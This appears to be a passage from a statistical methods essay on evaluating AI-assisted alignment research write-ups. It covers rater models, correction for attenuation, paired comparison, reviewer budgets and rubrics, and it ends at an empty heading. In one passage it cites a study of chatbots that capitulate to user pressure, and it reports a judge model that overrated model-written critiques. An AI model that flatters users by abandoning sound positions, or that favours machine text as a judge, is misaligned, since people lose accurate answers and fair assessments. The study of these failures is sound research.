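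The objection still matters when AI help changes how much write-ups vary. Suppose assisted write-ups all have a quality of 6, and unassisted ones are half 4s and half 8s, so both groups average 6. If a reviewer gives the 8s a 7 but scores the rest accurately, the unassisted average falls to 5.5, and AI help appears to add half a point. Subtracting the reviewer's average doesn't remove this difference, because the reviewer underrates only the best write-ups, not all of them equally. A Rasch model with separate thresholds for each reviewer could represent this pattern, but on a 10-point scale it needs nine thresholds per reviewer, and a reviewer in a study of 60 write-ups might give only 30 scores.

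### One assistance effect for each school

The hierarchical model has a single assistance effect, so if schools react to AI help in opposite ways, its estimate will be their average. Researchers can avoid this by adding a school-by-assistance interaction, which gives each school its own effect. The chairs in 2014 pointed out that their model could easily include group terms, such as whether a reviewer was a student. Sachdeva and Boudol use interaction terms to test whether a rater treats some questions or target groups differently from others.

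With schools A and B, the model becomes:

score = overall mean + assistance effect for the reviewer's school + write-up quality + school's view of the write-up + reviewer severity + reviewer's own reaction to AI help + remaining disagreement

The invented study has 30 write-ups per group and three reviewers from each school, and every reviewer scores every write-up. Each school's effect then has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of 0.33, so the study has 80% power only if the schools' reactions to AI help differ by about 0.9 points. Smaller differences will usually go undetected, so a nonsignificant interaction doesn't justify reporting only the average.

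Those figures don't account for differences in how individual reviewers react to AI help. If reviewers within a school differ in this reaction with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of a school's effect rises to 0.45, and with three reviewers per school, more write-ups can't bring it below 0.29. A model without a term for these differences would attribute the reviewers' personal reactions to their school.

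Shrinkage is risky with only two or three schools, because there is almost no information about how much schools vary in general, and a model that assumes they vary little will pull opposite effects towards each other. It is better to estimate each school's effect separately and report each one with its confidence interval. An average can follow, with the weights stated.

### What the data must contain

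A rater model can't recover information that the study didn't collect. A study that wants all the terms above needs:

- Reviewers who overlap, including across schools, so that the model can tell a generous reviewer from a good batch.
- Reviewers who each score both assisted and unassisted work.
- Several reviewers per school, since one person's taste looks the same as a school's standard.
- Some write-ups that the same reviewer scores twice, to separate taste from repeat noise.

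Scores can be hard to compare across topics when reviewer overlap is not planned, as at ICLR. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. Each topic draws on its own pool of reviewers, and the pools overlap only partly. Among papers with an average score near 5, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. With about 80 papers per topic, chance alone would produce roughly 39% and 20%.

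That comparison picks out the extremes and combines six years of data. Within 2026, the typical gap between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points, which could be mostly chance if the topics had around 60 papers each. A joint test that controls for score and year gives moderate evidence that topic matters (p = 0.018). Xu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show equal quality at equal scores. Area chairs may be correcting for a harsh field or using information that the score leaves out, and the data can't distinguish these explanations without a planned link between the pools. An alignment study in which interpretability researchers score only interpretability work would also lack that link.

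The number of reviewers limits the estimates more than the number of write-ups does. With six reviewers, the estimated variance in severity has a standard error of about 63% of its true value, however many write-ups they score. The variance of repeat noise is easier to estimate, with a standard error of about 32% from 20 repeated scores and 20% from 50.

### Correcting for attenuation

Once a study has a reliability estimate, dividing the observed standardised difference by √reliability undoes the attenuation. In the invented study with one reviewer, the observed difference averages 0.316, or 0.32 rounded, and the true one is 0.5. The answer depends heavily on the reliability that goes in:

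| Reliability used | Corrected difference |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 |

A team that borrowed a reliability of 0.25 from another study would overstate the benefit by about a quarter, and might not be able to detect the mistake from its own data. The correction becomes extreme when reliability is low. In the diabetes study, the clinicians' own answers had a reliability of 0.045, so the correction would multiply any difference by 4.7.

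The correction should use the reliability within each group, not the pooled figure, and that reliability should come from reviewers as varied as the population the study is meant to describe. In the invented study, three reviewers from one school would produce an average standardised difference of 0.37. Correcting it with the reliability of 0.82 implied by their agreement gives 0.41. Only the reliability for quality across schools, 0.55, brings it back to 0.5.

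The correction adds no power, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the estimate. With 30 write-ups per group, an observed difference of 0.32 has an interval from about −0.19 to 0.82. Dividing by √0.4 gives 0.5, with an interval from −0.30 to 1.30. Both intervals include zero, and the p-value is the same. The corrected interval is slightly too narrow because it ignores uncertainty in the reliability. A corrected figure should therefore appear beside the uncorrected one, together with the reliability and its margin of error. A hierarchical model can make the correction in one step by dividing its estimated assistance effect by its estimated standard deviation of quality, so that the result reflects the uncertainty in both.

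### What no rater model can repair

A rater model defines quality as whatever reviewers' scores have in common. If every reviewer misses the same flaws, that shared error becomes part of the estimated quality. In the earlier example, where reviewers miss serious flaws more often in assisted work, the model would estimate the same false 0.4-point benefit with a small standard error.

Reviewers who recognise AI-assisted work cause a similar problem. If they penalise anything that looks AI-written, the model's estimate of the assistance effect will include that penalty. Researchers could ask reviewers to guess the source of each write-up and add the guess to the model, but this works only if wrong guesses are unrelated to quality. That condition fails if reviewers assume that clumsy write-ups come from people or that bland ones come from machines. If every guess is right, the guess and the assistance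 are the same variable, and no analysis can separate their effects.

A model also can't reliably predict how a school missing from the panel would score the work. In principle, the variation between the schools in a study gives a range for a new school, but with only two schools that range can be too wide to be useful. If their assistance effects were measured perfectly at +1 and −1 on a 10-point scale, the 95% prediction interval for a third school would extend 22 points either way.

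## Scoring by paired comparison

Much of the trouble with severity and scales comes from asking reviewers for a number. In a paired comparison, a reviewer reads two write-ups and says which is better, without grading either. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical basis in 1927 with his law of comparative judgement, and education researchers now often use it to assess student work. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) re-analysed 101 sets of comparisons of things as different as students' work, mathematical proofs, cold-brew coffees and posts in the Brazilian cabinet.

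### From votes to strengths

Thurstone assumed that a reviewer's impression of an item varies around its true quality, following a normal distribution, and that the reviewer picks whichever item makes the better impression at the time. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is then:

P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((quality of *i* − quality of *j*) / √(noise variance of *i* + noise variance of *j*))

In the invented study, the remaining disagreement has a variance of 1.5, so a reviewer who compares two write-ups one point apart picks the better one with probability Φ(1 / √3), or 72%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

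The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is now more common. It gives each write-up a strength and uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(strength of *i* − strength of *j*) / (1 + exp(strength of *i* − strength of *j*))

Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance. The two models' predictions rarely differ by more than one or two percentage points, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the models as two versions of the same kind of regression.

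Suppose ten reviewers each compare all six pairs of four write-ups. W and X are assisted, and Y and Z are unassisted. Each row shows how often a write-up beat the others:

| | Beat W | Beat X | Beat Y | Beat Z | Total wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (assisted) | – | 8 | 7 | 9 | 24 | 1.10 |
| X (assisted) | 2 | – | 5 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Y (unassisted) | 3 | 5 | – | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Z (unassisted) | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | −1.10 |

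The fitted strengths make each write-up's expected wins equal its actual wins. With the strengths in the table, W should beat X and Y 75% of the time each and Z 90% of the time. In ten comparisons with each, it should win 7.5 + 7.5 + 9 = 24, as observed.

The assisted write-ups have an average strength of 0.55 and the unassisted ones −0.55, so the estimated effect of assistance is 1.10. A write-up 1.10 stronger than another would win three out of four comparisons between them.

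Counting only the randomness in the votes can understate the uncertainty of this estimate. It gives a standard error of about 0.38, which makes the effect look clearly significant. But the two write-ups within each group also differ by 1.10, and treating them as a sample of two from each kind of work gives a standard error of about 0.78, so the effect is no longer significant. Asking more reviewers to compare the same four write-ups would reduce the first standard error but have little effect on the second.

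### What a comparison removes and what it leaves

A reviewer who scores everything two points low lowers both write-ups in a pair equally, so severity can't affect the choice. Other differences in how reviewers use a scale can't affect it either. A reviewer who bunches all good work between 7 and 8 still prefers a write-up that deserves a 9 to one that deserves an 8. Wang and Shah object to calibration because reviewers' scales may be distorted in any way, as long as scores rise with quality. That objection doesn't apply to votes.

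Researchers often treat grades as if the steps between them were equal. Comparing arguments doesn't require that assumption, which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) give as a reason to compare instead of grade in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They also cite earlier work that found comparing easier and more consistent than grading. That may not hold for alignment research, since the researchers who compared AI-generated ideas in *Ideation Arena* agreed only slightly more often than chance.

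How much paired comparison helps depends on the scoring design it replaces. If every reviewer grades equal numbers of assisted and unassisted write-ups, reviewers' severity already cancels out of the measured difference between the two groups, and paired comparison removes only distortions from the grading scale. It helps more when reviewers give only a handful of grades each, too few for a rater model to estimate how they grade.

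Paired comparison does not remove repeat noise, taste, school disagreement or shared error, because they all change which write-up a reviewer thinks is better. In three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different food.

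Comparison may also make AI help easier to recognise, because a reviewer who knows that one of the two write-ups is assisted only has to work out which. Under the standard signal detection model, a reviewer who could identify the source of a single write-up 80% of the time would pick out the assisted one in such a pair about 88% of the time. Including some pairs in which both write-ups are assisted, or neither is, would make guessing harder.

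### Two write-ups on the same question

In an unmatched comparison, an assisted write-up can win because its question was easier to write well about. A matched pair contains an assisted and an unassisted write-up on the same question, so the difficulty of the question cancels. A reviewer's opinion of the topic also cancels, because a reviewer who thinks interpretability is a waste of time will mark down both write-ups on an interpretability question.

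To see how much this helps, suppose that in the invented study the question accounts for 0.5 of the quality variance of 1, and that reviewers' opinions of the question account for 0.5 of the disagreement variance of 1.5. Each pair gets one vote:

| | Unmatched pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between the reviewer's two impressions | 2 × (1 + 1.5) = 5 | 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3 |
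| How often assisted work is truly better | 64% | 69% |
| How often one reviewer prefers it | 59% | 61% |
| Pairs needed for 80% power | about 250 | about 150 |

Matching reduces the number of pairs needed by 40%. The reduction is the same if reviewers grade the write-ups, so a team that prefers grades should still match. Matching also raises the true win rate from 64% to 69%, even though AI help adds half a point in both designs, so win rates from matched and unmatched studies aren't comparable.

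If each write-up is compared only with its partner, the votes give a win rate for assisted work but can't rank all the write-ups, because no comparisons link one question to another. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimated strengths may become unstable when comparisons are few or poorly connected. A write-up that wins all its comparisons is an extreme case, since raising its estimated strength always improves the model's fit. Comparing some write-ups across questions would link the pairs.

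### How noise pulls win rates towards 50%

The difference in quality between two randomly chosen write-ups has a variance of 2, so a half-point benefit gives assisted work a true win rate of Φ(0.5 / √2) = 64%. Reviewer disagreement adds a variance of 1.5 to each write-up's score, which raises the variance of the difference to 5 and lowers the measured win rate to Φ(0.5 / √5) = 59%. The reviewer picks the worse write-up in about 27% of pairings. These mistakes go in both directions, but assisted work is better in more of the pairings, so it loses more votes than it gains.

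The shrinkage is attenuation in another form, and depends on the same reliability. For a true standardised difference of 0.5 and unmatched pairs with one vote each:

| Reliability of one reviewer | Recorded win rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | about 100 |
| 0.72 (as implied by LMCA's ceiling) | 62% | about 140 |
| 0.4 (invented study) | 59% | about 250 |
| 0.3 (conference reviewer) | 58% | about 330 |
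| 0.1 (first-round proposal scores) | 54% | about 990 |

The invented study needed 157 write-ups per group with grades from one reviewer. It would need more with votes, because a vote records which write-up won but not by how much.

The 54% in the last row is hard to distinguish from the even split between AI-generated and human-written proposals in the side experiment by Baig and colleagues.

The correction for attenuation also applies to win rates. A win rate of 59% corresponds to a z-score of 0.224. Dividing by √0.4 gives 0.354, which converts back to a win rate of 64%.

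Disagreement does more harm on some pairs than on others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, separates close pairs from pairs that are far apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, votes on two nearly equal items should go either way, and inconsistent votes average out. A wrong verdict on two very different items does more damage because it pulls the estimated strengths together and worsens the ranking. Agreement statistics weight every pair equally, so they give too much weight to disagreement on close pairs, which affects the ranking least.

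A panel that agrees little can therefore still rank work well if its disagreements are about close pairs. This helps less in a study of AI assistance, where competent authors answer the same question and most pairs are close. The result then depends on a slight majority across many near-even votes, and a small bias towards or against AI text can produce that majority.

### Reviewers who differ in accuracy or school

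The basic model treats all reviewers as equally accurate. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) traces one remedy to a 2013 model by Chen and others, which estimates the quality of the items and the reliability of the raters together. A version that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes multiplies the gap in strength by an accuracy number for each reviewer:

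log odds that the reviewer picks *i* = accuracy × (strength of *i* − strength of *j*)

If two write-ups are 1 apart in strength, a reviewer with an accuracy of 2 picks the stronger one 88% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.25 does so 56% of the time. The model gives the second reviewer's votes much less weight.

Estimating each reviewer's accuracy is useful when crowdworkers click at random. It's risky on an alignment panel, because the model calculates accuracy from how well a reviewer's votes fit the strengths that everyone's votes imply. If five reviewers belong to one research school and the sixth to another, the sixth will look inaccurate, and the scores will be biased towards the majority's standards.

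*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes differences in judges' reliability from differences in preference between populations, and notes that models of preference usually assume that all comparisons are equally reliable. A panel with both kinds of difference needs terms for both. For preferences, researchers can give each school its own assistance effect:

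log odds that the reviewer picks *i* = strength of *i* − strength of *j* + school's assistance effect × (assisted *i* − assisted *j*)

"Assisted" is 1 for an assisted write-up and 0 for an unassisted one, so the last term matters only when a pair contains one of each. In the earlier example, reviewers from school A score a write-up one point higher for AI help, and reviewers from school B score it one point lower. One reviewer from school A would then prefer assisted work in 67% of unmatched pairings, and one from school B in 33%. An even mix of the two would prefer it in 50%.

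When each reviewer casts only a few votes, such models can fit noise. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, a 2025 paper on a mental healthcare dataset, addresses this with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model. The model uses each annotator's answers across all the questions to smooth the results while keeping real differences between annotators.

### Circular preferences

Sometimes a panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of strengths fits all three preferences, because A would have to be stronger than itself. A single circle may still be due to chance. If three write-ups are equally good and reviewers choose at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a circle appears a quarter of the time.

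A circle can also come from combining several qualities. Suppose three write-ups have these ranks, with 1 the best:

| | Rigour | Importance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A reviewer who prefers whichever write-up is better on more qualities will choose A over B for rigour and importance, B over C for rigour and clarity, and C over A for importance and clarity. These choices form a cycle even though the reviewer hasn't made a mistake. The same cycle appears if the reviewers come from three research schools that each care about a different one of these qualities. Each reviewer's ranking is then consistent, and the cycle appears only when the panel takes a majority vote.

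More votes can tell the two causes apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds around any loop add up to zero:

log odds(A beats B) + log odds(B beats C) + log odds(C beats A) = 0

Suppose each pair gets 20 independent votes, split 14 to 6 in the direction of the circle. Each log odds is ln(14 / 6) = 0.85, and the three sum to 2.54 with a standard error of about 0.85. That sum is three standard errors from zero, which is hard to attribute to noise. If the circle were an accident, the votes would move towards a consistent order as more came in.

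A study with 60 write-ups has 34,220 possible groups of three, and some will look circular by chance, so researchers have to choose the loop before they see the votes or test all the loops together. Kinnear and colleagues point to a set of checks that other statisticians published in 2022, which includes a test of whether assessors broadly agree on one ranking. They did not apply it to their 101 datasets.

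If a circle is real, the next step is to have reviewers vote on each quality separately and to analyse each school's votes separately. In the example, the circle disappears once reviewers vote on rigour alone. For the argument dataset that Ocampo and colleagues used, crowdworkers voted separately on logic, persuasiveness and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement, and each quality has its own ranking. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody can check how often a second would have agreed.

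### Ranking error in LMCA

The conceptual argument dataset LMCA collects scores, but Cooper and colleagues also used them as comparisons. Their weighted pairwise ranking error takes every pair of critiques of the same position and asks whether a judge puts the two in the same order as the experts' overall scores:

- If the order matches, the error is 0.
- If the order is reversed, the error is the gap between the experts' two scores.
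- If the judge scores the two equally, the error is half that gap.

Cooper and colleagues average the errors within each position and then across positions. If the experts gave 0.45 and 0.43, reversing the order counts as an error of only 0.02, while reversing 0.9 and 0.2 counts as 0.7. The weighting follows the same reasoning as the distinction between close and distant pairs. Cooper and colleagues say that errors on narrow preferences matter less, and that they are less sure these are errors at all.

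GPT-5 had the lowest error against Emery Cooper's ratings, at 0.080 (95% margin of 0.016), over 856 pairs of critiques on 255 positions. Random guessing had an error of 0.173. In the rating test, several experts scored the same 52 critiques, and error was measured against the average of their final ratings. The experts' first ratings had errors of 0.007 to 0.024, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.068.

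GPT-5's error was about three to ten times the experts'. The gap was smaller on the distance measure, where GPT-5 was about 1.3 to 2 times as far from the final average as the experts were. The experts may agree more about which critique is better than about what score each deserves. But GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07, larger than its score, so its interval includes all the experts' scores. The 52 critiques cover only 19 positions, which leaves few pairs to compare, and the final average included each expert's own final ratings. Cooper and colleagues advise taking these results "with a large pinch of salt".

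Later models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a forum post on LMCA, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B, on a small evaluation that isn't directly comparable with the GPT-5 figures. The post also gives a reason for caution about having AI judges vote on assisted and unassisted work. Among critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones but only 10% of the human-written ones. Judge models had helped select the model-written critiques, which may explain part of the gap. Training Qwen on the expert ratings removed these extreme mistakes on the test critiques.

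### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Researchers who use comparisons usually report scale separation reliability, which they calculate from the fitted strengths:

reliability = (variance of the estimated strengths − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated strengths

If the estimated strengths have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 1, reliability is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

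To save votes, some systems choose pairs adaptively, matching write-ups that have done about equally well so far. This can badly inflate the reliability statistic. In simulations by Bramley and Wheadon (2015), reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, adaptive pairing could give values above 0.8 even for random data. This probably happens because a write-up that wins its first few comparisons by chance then meets other early winners, and seldom meets the weaker write-ups that might correct its score. The estimated strengths therefore spread out. If their standard deviation in the example grows from 2 to 3 while the standard error stays at 1, reliability rises from 0.75 to 0.89 without any improvement in the judgements.

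The effect appears in real data. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. A study of 60 write-ups can avoid the effect simply by drawing its pairs at random before voting starts. A team that does pair adaptively should measure reliability with a second panel that has its own pairs.

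*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that the separation statistic may also overestimate reliability when raters hold different underlying truths, as they do on a panel with several research schools. Random pairing doesn't solve this problem. Kinnear and colleagues compared the statistic with split-halves reliability, which they measured by dividing the assessors into two random groups, fitting the model to each group's votes and correlating the strengths. They concluded that researchers could use the separation statistic as a stand-in for agreement between panels if they raised the usual minimum from 0.7 to 0.8. They still recommend split-halves for new kinds of material, which would include alignment write-ups. Splitting the panel by school would be more informative than splitting it at random.

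### The number of comparisons

Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 20 comparisons per item, and the simulations in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* led to a guideline of 41. Each comparison involves two items, so a study with 60 write-ups needs 600 comparisons by the first rule and 1,230 by the second.

By a rough calculation, 20 votes per write-up in the invented study would give a reliability a little under 0.8, but would require 600 comparisons and up to 1,200 readings. Five grades per write-up would give 0.77 with 300 readings. The extra reading may not matter for short critiques, but few experts will read hundreds of pairs of twenty-page papers.

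Reviewers can read less per comparison by comparing each write-up with several others. A reviewer who reads ten write-ups can compare 45 pairs. In one study in the meta-analysis, 22 mathematicians compared a set of nine proofs. Reusing write-ups saves less reading than the number of pairs suggests, however, because a reviewer who misreads one write-up carries the mistake into all nine comparisons that include it.

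Paired comparison is worth using for long write-ups only if experts' comparisons are considerably less noisy than their grades. Its advocates believe they are, at least for qualities that are hard to define. Nobody seems to have tested this with alignment research, but a pilot in which the same reviewers do both would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### A relative scale

Critics also object that a ranking doesn't show how much better one write-up is than another. Strengths do show this, but their units depend on the reviewers. A half-point benefit in the invented study corresponds to a strength difference of about 0.5. If the reviewers' disagreement had twice the variance, the same benefit would correspond to a difference of about 0.35. Strength differences, like standardised differences, therefore shrink when reviewers disagree more.

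A more serious limitation is that the model sets the average strength to about zero, whatever the quality of the work. The strengths could be the same if all 60 write-ups were worthless as if all were excellent. A study could find that assisted safety arguments beat unassisted ones 70% of the time even though neither kind is good enough to rely on.

Anchors solve part of this problem. The team can add a few write-ups of known standing to the pool, such as a paper that a leading workshop rejected and one that other researchers have since built on. If these have strengths of −1 and 1, an assistance effect of 0.5 covers a quarter of the distance between them, and readers can see whether typical assisted work falls nearer the good anchor or the bad one. Reviewers must not recognise the anchors, which is difficult to ensure in a small field. The team could avoid that difficulty by asking reviewers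 to grade a subset of the write-ups, or to say whether the winner of each pair is good enough to act on, but the answers would again depend on how severe each reviewer is.

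## Choosing the number of reviewers, the rubric and the rules for discussion

A team planning a study of AI assistance has to decide how many reviewers read each write-up, what they score under the rubric and whether they may talk to one another. Each decision changes the noise in the scores, and a formula gives the effect of the number of reviewers.

### The best number for a fixed budget

Reviews and write-ups compete for the same money. Suppose a write-up takes a researcher 20 hours to produce and a reviewer one hour to score. With *k* reviewers it costs 20 + *k* hours, so every extra reviewer means slightly fewer write-ups. Putting that cost into the standard error formula gives:

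squared standard error = 4 × (quality variance + disagreement variance / *k*) × (write-up cost + *k* × review cost) / budget

Severity is absent because the same reviewers score both groups. If you multiply out the two brackets, only two of the four terms depend on *k*. One is quality variance × *k* × review cost, which grows, and the other is disagreement variance × write-up cost / *k*, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that happens at:

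best *k* = √((disagreement variance / quality variance) × (write-up cost / review cost))

In the invented study this is √(1.5 × 20) = 5.5. Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, solved a more general version, finding the highest reliability possible within a budget when several sources of error matter. Marcoulides (1993), in *Maximizing Power in Generalizability Studies Under Budget Constraints*, did the same for statistical power.

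With 1,500 hours to spend, the choices look like this:

| Reviewers per write-up | Write-ups in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 58 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 37 | 0.34 |

Five and six reviewers tie for the smallest standard error. With three or ten, it is only 3% larger, so a team can choose a number without knowing the variances precisely. A single reviewer is a much worse choice, with a standard error 27% larger.

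The ratio of the two variances equals (1 − reliability) / reliability for one reviewer with severity ignored, so a team can start from any reliability estimate it trusts:

| Hours to produce a write-up, per hour of review | Reliability 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 or 6 | 7 | 13 |

Studies of grant review suggest planning for low single-reviewer reliability. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists reliabilities of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23 from different fields, which would call for eight or nine reviewers at a cost ratio of 20. It also lists one study with a reliability of 0.80, for which two reviewers would be enough.

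These numbers suit a comparison between groups. A team that also wants to pick out the best individual write-ups needs more reviewers, though each added reviewer helps less there too. *Peer-review under review* (2018) simulated panels that rank requests for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Two panels of one referee each agreed on 33% of the top quarter, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was 45% with three referees per panel and 70% with twenty. Going from five to ten referees multiplied agreement by only 1.17.

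### When write-ups are cheap

If AI systems cut the time needed to produce a write-up from 20 hours to one, the best number of reviewers per write-up in the invented study falls to one. The 1,500 hours are then enough for 750 write-ups with one review each, and the standard error drops to 0.12.

Work on data labelling, where items usually already exist and are free, agrees with this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two strategies on three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion by people. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 budget simulations, and significantly better in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions of the panel's votes by only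 32–38% as much as the first.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that more ratings per item worked better when models were scored by their average distance from the human ratings, but more items worked better when the score counted which model came closer on each item. More ratings per item probably helped because the simulations tested whether a model matches people's ratings, so a poor estimate of those ratings directly affects the result, whereas a study of AI assistance needs only the difference between two averages.

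However, one review per write-up leaves no way to estimate reliability, so at least 50 or 100 of the write-ups need a second reviewer. Write-ups from one AI system also resemble one another, so 750 of them contain less information than the formula assumes. The alignment field may not be able to supply 750 hours of expert reading, whatever the budget.

Write-ups may also take less time in only one group, for example if an assisted write-up takes 4 hours and an unassisted one still takes 20. The most efficient design then assigns three reviewers to each assisted write-up and five or six to each unassisted one, and includes about twice as many assisted write-ups as unassisted ones. Using equal numbers of each, with five reviewers per write-up, raises the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.24, so this simpler design seems better.

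### Assigning reviewers when nobody can read everything

Every reviewer should score equal numbers of assisted and unassisted write-ups. This cancels out differences in severity between reviewers and shows whether a particular reviewer favours or penalises assisted work. If a reviewer reads only assisted write-ups and scores them low, you can't tell from the scores whether they dislike AI prose or score everything low.

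Few experts will spend the 60 hours it takes to read 60 write-ups. The team can divide the reading and keep the comparison fair if it plans the division in advance. Suppose there are 30 research questions, each with one assisted and one unassisted write-up, and three research schools that each supply six reviewers. Each write-up gets six scores, two from each school. Six is close to the best number. With only three schools, adding reviewers can't remove all of the disagreement between schools, which lowers the optimum from 5.5 reviewers per write-up to about four. Three and six reviewers then do almost equally well, but only six gives two readers per school, which the team needs to tell a school's standards from one person's taste.

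The assignment takes three steps:

1. Six people form 15 possible pairs. In each school, the team gives each pair two questions at random. Each reviewer belongs to five pairs, so they get ten questions and read 20 write-ups, ten of them assisted.
2. Each reviewer reads in random order, with other questions between the two write-ups on the same one, so that they are less likely to compare them directly.
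3. Some weeks later, each reviewer scores two of the write-ups again. The 36 repeats give the variance of repeat noise to within about 24%.

Any two reviewers from the same school have four write-ups in common, and two from different schools have between six and seven in common on average, which is enough overlap to fit a rater model.

Six reviewers who each read all 60 write-ups would produce the same 360 first scores as 18 reviewers who each read 20, but the result would be less certain. If reviewers' reactions to AI help vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.36 with six reviewers and 0.32 with 18. If only nine reviewers are available, each reads 40 write-ups and the standard error is 0.34.

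Researchers often overlook this dependence on who the reviewers were. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to see how it affects significance tests between two simulated models. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the resampling drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. In a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. The fivefold increase is approximate because they tested only a few rating totals.

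### Tighter rubrics

Clearer definitions usually raise agreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wanted to know whether chatbots that change their position under pressure from a user do so for a good reason. Three annotators judged each change as principled, mixed or a capitulation. In a pilot of 30 conversations their kappa was 0.52, below the 0.7 that the researchers had set as a minimum. The researchers then made three changes:

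- An annotator who called a change principled had to quote the words that showed it.
- Ambiguous cases counted as capitulation.
- A new category took the borderline cases between mixed and capitulation.

Kappa was 0.74 on a new sample of 60 conversations. Some of the gain probably came from practice or from easier conversations, because kappa also rose from 0.71 to 0.78 and from 0.68 to 0.81 on the rubric's two other qualities, which the changes did not address.

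The rule for ambiguous cases also raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement, because annotators who can't decide all give the answer the rubric supplies. The rule shifts the results as well, since every doubtful case counts against the chatbot. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their rates of principled change upper bounds, but a rule that moves doubtful cases out of that category should make them lower bounds.

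A pilot shows which parts of a rubric need work. Before the main scoring in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three raters scored 15 chatbot answers. Their average scores were 3.31, 3.79 and 4.17, and the intraclass correlation for the average of the three was 0.35, which implies about 0.15 for one rater. They disagreed most on personalisation and patient-centredness. The raters met, agreed on more concrete signs of both, and then scored the full set of 312 answers separately.

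*FactPICO* (2024), which tested the accuracy of AI-written summaries of medical trials, gives better evidence that such training carries over. Rewritten instructions improved agreement, but the evaluators still differed about which patients a trial studied and what outcomes it measured. They then discussed the documents they disagreed on most. Afterwards, they scored 15 new documents without discussion and agreed better on these than on all 75 documents they both scored.

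### The grading scale

The effect of the scale on people is small. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed:

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the 12 people's average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability implied for one person | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
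| Agreement between the people's average and the models' average | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The second row uses the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to estimate the reliability of one person's ratings. Averaging 12 people's ratings hides most of the difference between scales, so the dip on the 0–10 scale is easier to see for one person. But the dip came almost entirely from the six men, whose average had a reliability of 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the others. The reliability of the six women's average stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. Because the difference depends on six people, it is a weak reason to prefer one scale.

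Using the same scale for assisted and unassisted work in a study matters more, especially if language models do some of the scoring. On open-ended tasks, the scores that models gave changed noticeably with the scale.

### How a rubric can hide the disagreement

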